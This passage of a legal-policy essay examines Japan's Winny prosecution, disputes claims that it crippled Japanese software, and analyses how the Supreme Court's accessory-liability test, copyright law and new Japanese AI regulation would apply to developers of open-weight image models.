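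Sceptics can also point out that the case gave developers some protection, because knowing that some users will infringe is no longer enough for a conviction. Dan doubts that this helps much during police questioning. He told engineers that police used to press suspects to say they had written a program in order to infringe copyright, and now press them to say they knew that illegal use was not exceptional.

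Dan also objected to an April 2019 Yokohama judgment about Android Analyzer, a program that people could install on someone else's phone from a computer, though its licence required the owner's consent. The court held that a program can count as malware if a "non-exceptional range" of phone users are likely to have it run on their phones against their will. The Supreme Court had used that phrase to limit a developer's liability for other people's crimes. Dan argued that in a malware case it could make someone guilty for writing a program because of how others might use it.

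### A lost industry

Kidokoro's evidence for a national loss is even weaker. He points out that seven of the world's ten most valuable companies were Japanese in 1989, and none in 2019. But five of the seven were financial firms, one was Tokyo Electric Power, and the only technology company was the telephone company NTT, so the change mostly reflects the decline of Japanese banks. He also compares economic growth in 2021 in countries with and without an American-style fair use rule, which permits unlicensed copying if it is fair. A single year's growth during the recovery from the pandemic has little to do with copyright and even less to do with Winny.

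The timing also fits poorly with the claim that the prosecution held back Japanese software. Apple opened its music store in April 2003 and Skype launched that August, before police had arrested even Winny's users. YouTube relied on central servers, so Kaneko's technology would not have given Japan an obvious lead over it. Kidokoro also mentions the messaging app LINE as a successful use of P2P technology. A Tokyo company launched it in June 2011, while Kaneko's case was still before the Supreme Court.

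P2P businesses also had trouble in other countries. Napster closed, and Grokster lost in the U.S. Supreme Court. A 2007 working-group paper from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes the lawsuit against another service, KaZaA, and its settlement, as well as BitTorrent's efforts to find lawful uses. Criminal charges were not unique to Japan either. Seguchi, an engineering ethicist at the Nagoya Institute of Technology, compares Kaneko with David LaMacchia, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom American prosecutors charged with wire fraud in 1994 over a bulletin board that people used to copy software. A judge dismissed that case before trial, whereas Kaneko spent years in court.

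Kidokoro gives two other explanations for Japan's weakness in internet services. The first is the "karaoke doctrine", which comes from a 1988 Supreme Court judgment. The court held that a bar owner infringed copyright when customers sang karaoke, because the owner controlled the singing and profited from it. Courts later applied the same reasoning to internet companies, including one that let people store their own music online and download it to their phones. The second is the lack of a fair use rule. Japanese companies had to wait for parliament to write a specific exception, while American companies could launch a service and defend it afterwards. Image search began in the United States in the 1990s, but according to Kidokoro it became lawful in Japan only in 2010.

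Engineers at the WIDE meetings offered other explanations. One who worked for an American company was surprised by how many of its engineers had legal qualifications. Others said that Japanese engineers seldom think of consulting a lawyer. Dan thought that American entertainment companies had learned from Napster that they could make money online, whereas Japanese ones were better at crushing new services.

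To separate the prosecution's effect from these other causes, a researcher could compare P2P with other Japanese internet services that faced the same copyright law but no criminal case like Kaneko's. If the prosecution did additional damage, P2P should have fallen further behind than those services. Kidokoro's own examples suggest a much broader problem, since search engines, online music storage and television services all ran into trouble under ordinary copyright law.

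## Whether the case fits developers of open AI models

Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run or modify them on their own computer, outside the developer's control. That September, someone used it to fake pictures of typhoon flooding in Shizuoka, and the pictures spread on social media. The developer of such a model is in much the same position as Kaneko, because some strangers will misuse it and nobody can recall the copies they already have.

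In *生成 AI と知的財産法上の諸問題* (2023), Hihara, a legal researcher at Ritsumeikan University, applies the Supreme Court's Winny decision directly to image generators and considers whether the developer or service provider is an accessory when a user's picture infringes copyright. Hihara argues that the generator is a neutral tool and that each user decides whether to infringe with it. To avoid an excessive chilling effect on development, Hihara says, courts should convict only if there is a concrete state of infringing use and the developer is aware of it and accepts it. Hihara cites a 2023 book on ChatGPT and legal practice as taking the same view.

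Hihara doesn't explain what a concrete state of infringing use would look like for an image generator, or discuss open-weight models separately from services that companies run on their own servers. The distinction matters because a company can close its own service but can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. For example, the Japanese company Radius Five ran a service called mimic, which imitated the style of the illustrations a user gave it. The company suspended mimic after one day because so many people were worried about abuse.

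Shuji Sado, the chairman of Open Source Group Japan, warns in *Open Source AI Impact* that new government guidelines could discourage developers from offering open-weight models in Japan, but does not mention Winny. Kidokoro cites Winny, but to make a general argument about copyright law and innovation, and remarks that nobody would charge the developer of the kitchen knife with aiding murder.

### What open models have in common with Winny

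An open-weight image model shares the features of Winny that mattered most to the Supreme Court. It has many lawful uses, its developer offers it free to everyone, and users decide what to make with it. The majority's view that early public release is a rational way to develop software also seems to apply to AI models.

Prosecutors would have a similar practical reason to pursue the developer, because someone who runs a model at home may leave no record of what they made, while the developer's name is usually on the download page.

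Hihara explains that Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets developers copy works for data analysis without permission, even for profit, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. So developers can usually build a model that is lawful in itself, as Kaneko's Winny was.

The developer of an open AI model is safer than Kaneko was in one respect. A Winny user who downloaded a film immediately offered it to everyone else. According to *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題* (Tamura 2025), a person who generates a picture of a famous character for private use generally does not infringe copyright. Posting the picture online usually does infringe, but posting is a crime only if the user acts intentionally. Private pictures therefore don't count towards the Supreme Court's test, however many there are.

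### What developers can control

AI developers have much more control over misuse than Kaneko did, since he had no separate piracy feature to remove. The developer of an image model chooses the training pictures and can add filters. Before release, the developer can test thousands of prompts and count how often the model copies a protected character or generates a nude image of a real person.

Filters have limits, though. Tamura gives the example of a 2024 Chinese case in which the Guangzhou Internet Court held a website liable because its image generator produced pictures of the television hero Ultraman. After the exclusive licensee of the Ultraman copyright sued, the website blocked the word "Ultraman", but users could still get the pictures by typing "Tiga", the name of one version of the character. Tamura points out that there are over a hundred versions, plus about a thousand monsters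 and aliens. Removing the influence of particular works from a trained model is also very difficult or prohibitively expensive. With an open-weight model, users may simply remove the filter.

Tamura would therefore usually treat the user as the infringer, with an exception for models built to reproduce particular works. The Hangzhou Internet Court dealt with such a model in 2024. One user of a platform had trained a small add-on to produce Ultraman, and others used it to make pictures that they posted there. The court held that the platform had aided its users' infringement, and Tamura thinks this would be the right result in Japan too. The add-on is like the special key that Toyoda's burglar ordered, and banning it would leave the general model available for other uses.

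Other scholars would go further. Tamura reports that some regard the developer who trained the model as the person who makes the infringing copy. Wu (2025), in *生成AI による著作権侵害の一考察*, argues that companies offering AI services should be liable if they neglect a duty of care. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that open models should meet the same legal standards as closed ones, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. A researcher like Kaneko might qualify, but a company that publishes a model to attract customers probably would not.

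Many AI developers are companies, which can afford lawyers and testers and can pay damages. This weakens one reason for prosecuting Kaneko, that a civil claim against an individual would have achieved little. But individuals publish models too, as the Ultraman add-on shows, and they risk longer prison terms than Kaneko did. The maximum for copyright infringement was three years when he released the two versions of Winny named in the charge. Parliament raised it to five years in 2004 and ten in 2006, although Hihara finds that recent sentences have mostly stayed at three years or less.

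### One image model at three moments

Suppose a developer publishes a free image model and 100,000 people download it. The training pictures included popular characters, but the developer did not design the model to copy them. Under the Supreme Court of Japan's test for widespread infringement, the developer's legal position changes over time.

On the day of release, there is no pattern of use to examine, so the prosecution would have to rely on the model's design and on what people did with similar models. The developer expects some users to infringe, but a general possibility of misuse is not enough to convict. Testing before release does not change this much. If 30 out of 100 prompts that name a character produce a recognisable copy, the developer knows what the model can do, but not how many users will type such prompts and publish the results. A court would very probably acquit, though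 it might convict if the developer knew that an almost identical earlier model had already led to widespread infringement.

Six months later, researchers report finding 40,000 infringing pictures online. That number alone doesn't satisfy the test, which depends on the share of users who infringe. If 2,000 users posted all the pictures, only 2% of those who downloaded the model infringed. If 30,000 users did, the share was 30%, and a court could hardly dismiss them as exceptions. Suppose the survey supports the higher figure and the developer reads it.

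The survey cannot make the original release a crime, because the developer must have perceived and accepted the high probability of infringement when supplying the model. Before the survey, the developer did not yet know of that probability. If the download page stays up afterward, however, later users get the model from a developer who does know. It is arguable whether leaving the page up counts as supplying the model again, because the case against Kaneko was about new versions. It probably should count, since the developer is still choosing to offer the file. This argument does not extend to copies that strangers have put on other websites, because the developer isn't supplying them.

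The developer then releases an improved version that draws more accurately and follows prompts more closely. This is close to what Kaneko did in September 2003, but the developer has a weaker defence. The majority acquitted Kaneko because it was not convinced he knew how common infringement was. A developer who has read a sound survey of infringement can't rely on that doubt, and a company may also have its own measurements.

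The developer could still argue that the new version changed the situation. If the developer removed the characters from the training pictures, and the share of prompts that produced a copy in tests fell from 30 in 100 to 1 in 100, there may no longer be a high probability of widespread infringement. Even if there is, the prosecution would find it harder to prove that the developer accepted it. A line in the licence forbidding infringement would help much less, because it would not show that the developer was unaware of the survey.

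This result gives developers a reason not to study misuse. Any survey they commission may become evidence for the prosecution, and if they avoid the subject they can say, as Kaneko could, that nobody had measured it. Justice Otani's approach would reduce this problem, because he was willing to infer knowledge without a measurement, but a legal duty to test and monitor would address it more directly.

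### Crimes other than copyright infringement

The Supreme Court wrote its test for copyright infringement, so applying it to other crimes needs a separate argument. Some of the Court's reasons easily extend to those crimes. Users of an AI model choose whether to commit fraud or break into computers, just as Winny's users chose whether to infringe, and fear of prosecution could discourage useful work in either case.

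Counting users works less well when a few of them can do enormous harm. If a million people use a model and ten of them use it to attack hospital computers, the attackers are 0.001% of users, which is plainly exceptional. A developer who had expected all ten attacks would be acquitted under the test for widespread misuse, and also under the test for a specific crime unless the developer knew that a particular attack was about to happen.

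A court could accept this result, reasoning that only the attackers are to blame. It could also hold that a smaller share of users is enough when the harm is graver. Shimada's view that "not exceptional" is partly a value judgment might allow this. Or the court could decide that the Supreme Court's special caution is limited to copyright cases and apply the ordinary definition of an accessory, under which knowing and accepting the risk might be enough. That would expose developers of almost any capable model to prosecution, since they can all foresee some serious misuse. But a rule under which the scale of the harm makes no difference is also hard to defend, particularly when the developer could easily have reduced the risk before release.

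Hihara describes a conviction over sexual images made with AI software. The defendant had put the faces of two celebrities onto performers in pornographic videos and published them on a website for registered members. The site labelled the videos as deepfakes, but the Tokyo District Court found on 2 September 2021 that viewers might still take them for real. It convicted the man of defamation and copyright infringement, fined him ¥1 million and gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence. Hihara mentions no charge against the developer of the software. The case predates Stable Diffusion and is little guide to how prosecutors would treat the developer of a model today. Hihara's 2023 article does not cover prosecutions over AI-written malware.

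A developer also cannot be an accessory unless the user commits a crime. Hihara notes that the offence of producing child pornography applies only when the child in the picture is real. Using an AI voice changer to perform in the voice of a well-known actor is not in itself a crime. Hihara wants to protect the developers of image models from prosecution, but thinks that voice technology needs tighter regulation and suggests that Japan could ban deepfakes in principle and issue permits for particular uses.

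### Damages and duties to prevent misuse

Kaneko's acquittal settled only whether the state could punish him. A civil court can award damages for negligence without proof that the developer knew of the infringement and accepted it. A copyright owner who wants an injunction does not even have to prove negligence. Tamura accepts that an AI service provider could owe damages for helping a user infringe, but would rarely find negligence unless the provider had an easy and affordable way to prevent the infringement.

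A bulletin by the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) describes guidelines intended to make liability for harm from AI more predictable. The guidelines' examples distinguish a person who uses a generated image without noticing that it resembles an existing one from a person who notices and uses it anyway. Another example concerns someone who intentionally sells an AI that often generates images resembling celebrities. Such a seller is much easier to blame than the developer of a general model.

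Hihara proposes that civil courts decide first when it is unclear whether someone has infringed copyright. In a dispute over the manga *Hi Score Girl*, a games company complained to the police that the artist had drawn its characters without permission. Police questioned the artist for months while a civil case over the same drawings was pending. The parties settled, and prosecutors brought no charges. If courts and prosecutors followed Hihara's proposal, AI developers could find out whether a practice was unlawful before they faced a criminal investigation.

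Japan has mostly regulated AI lightly so far. The AI law that parliament passed in May 2025 is mainly meant to promote the technology. It lets the government investigate AI service providers and give them guidance, but critics consider these powers weak (Jiji Press, 2026, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*).

The government then drew up a code on generative AI and intellectual property, and took public comments on a draft until 26 January 2026. Sado objected that the draft defined a developer very broadly, as anyone responsible for building a generative AI system who provides all or part of it to the public. Developers who accepted the code would have to report every year on how they followed each principle and answer certain requests about their training data, such as whether it included a particular web address. Under the draft, developers who used open-source software could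 disclose its name and licence instead when fuller disclosure was difficult. Sado doubted that this would help much, because projects that already published their model and data might still have to supply further information in the government's format. According to a follow-up post in the same discussion, Hugging Face, a website that hosts other people's models, might also have to collect statements from everyone who uploaded one.

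The government had adopted the code by 1 September 2026, according to *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026). It is not legally binding, but companies that decline to follow it must explain why. It covers foreign companies that offer AI in Japan and does not require them to disclose trade secrets or sensitive safety information. The code mostly covers what goes into a model, so it does little to settle who is responsible when a user commits a crime with one. It could still deter small developers if, as Sado fears, the paperwork is more trouble than a release in Japan is worth to them.

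On 24 November 2026, a panel of 12 experts began discussing who should be liable for harm from AI and how to compensate the people affected. The panel hopes to finish as early as June 2027, according to *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (Jiji Press, 2026). One of its main concerns is AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping for a user. If an agent buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel booking, current law does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible. The Winny decision is little help with this, because nobody in these examples has committed a crime.

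Three days later, a government AI panel outlined a bill to amend the 2025 law. The bill would introduce penalties and require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. Jiji Press thinks the government has OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The government has not yet submitted the bill to parliament.

A duty like this would work very differently from the law under which Kaneko was tried. A company could break it by failing to take the required measures, whether or not it knew how many customers were planning attacks, and perhaps before any attack took place. Such a duty would suit rare but serious misuse better than the Supreme Court's test does. It is less clear how it would apply to open-weight models, because Jiji's report refers to companies that provide services. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for attacks and block customers, but a developer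 who only publishes the weights would have to take any precautions before release, and might not count as a service provider.
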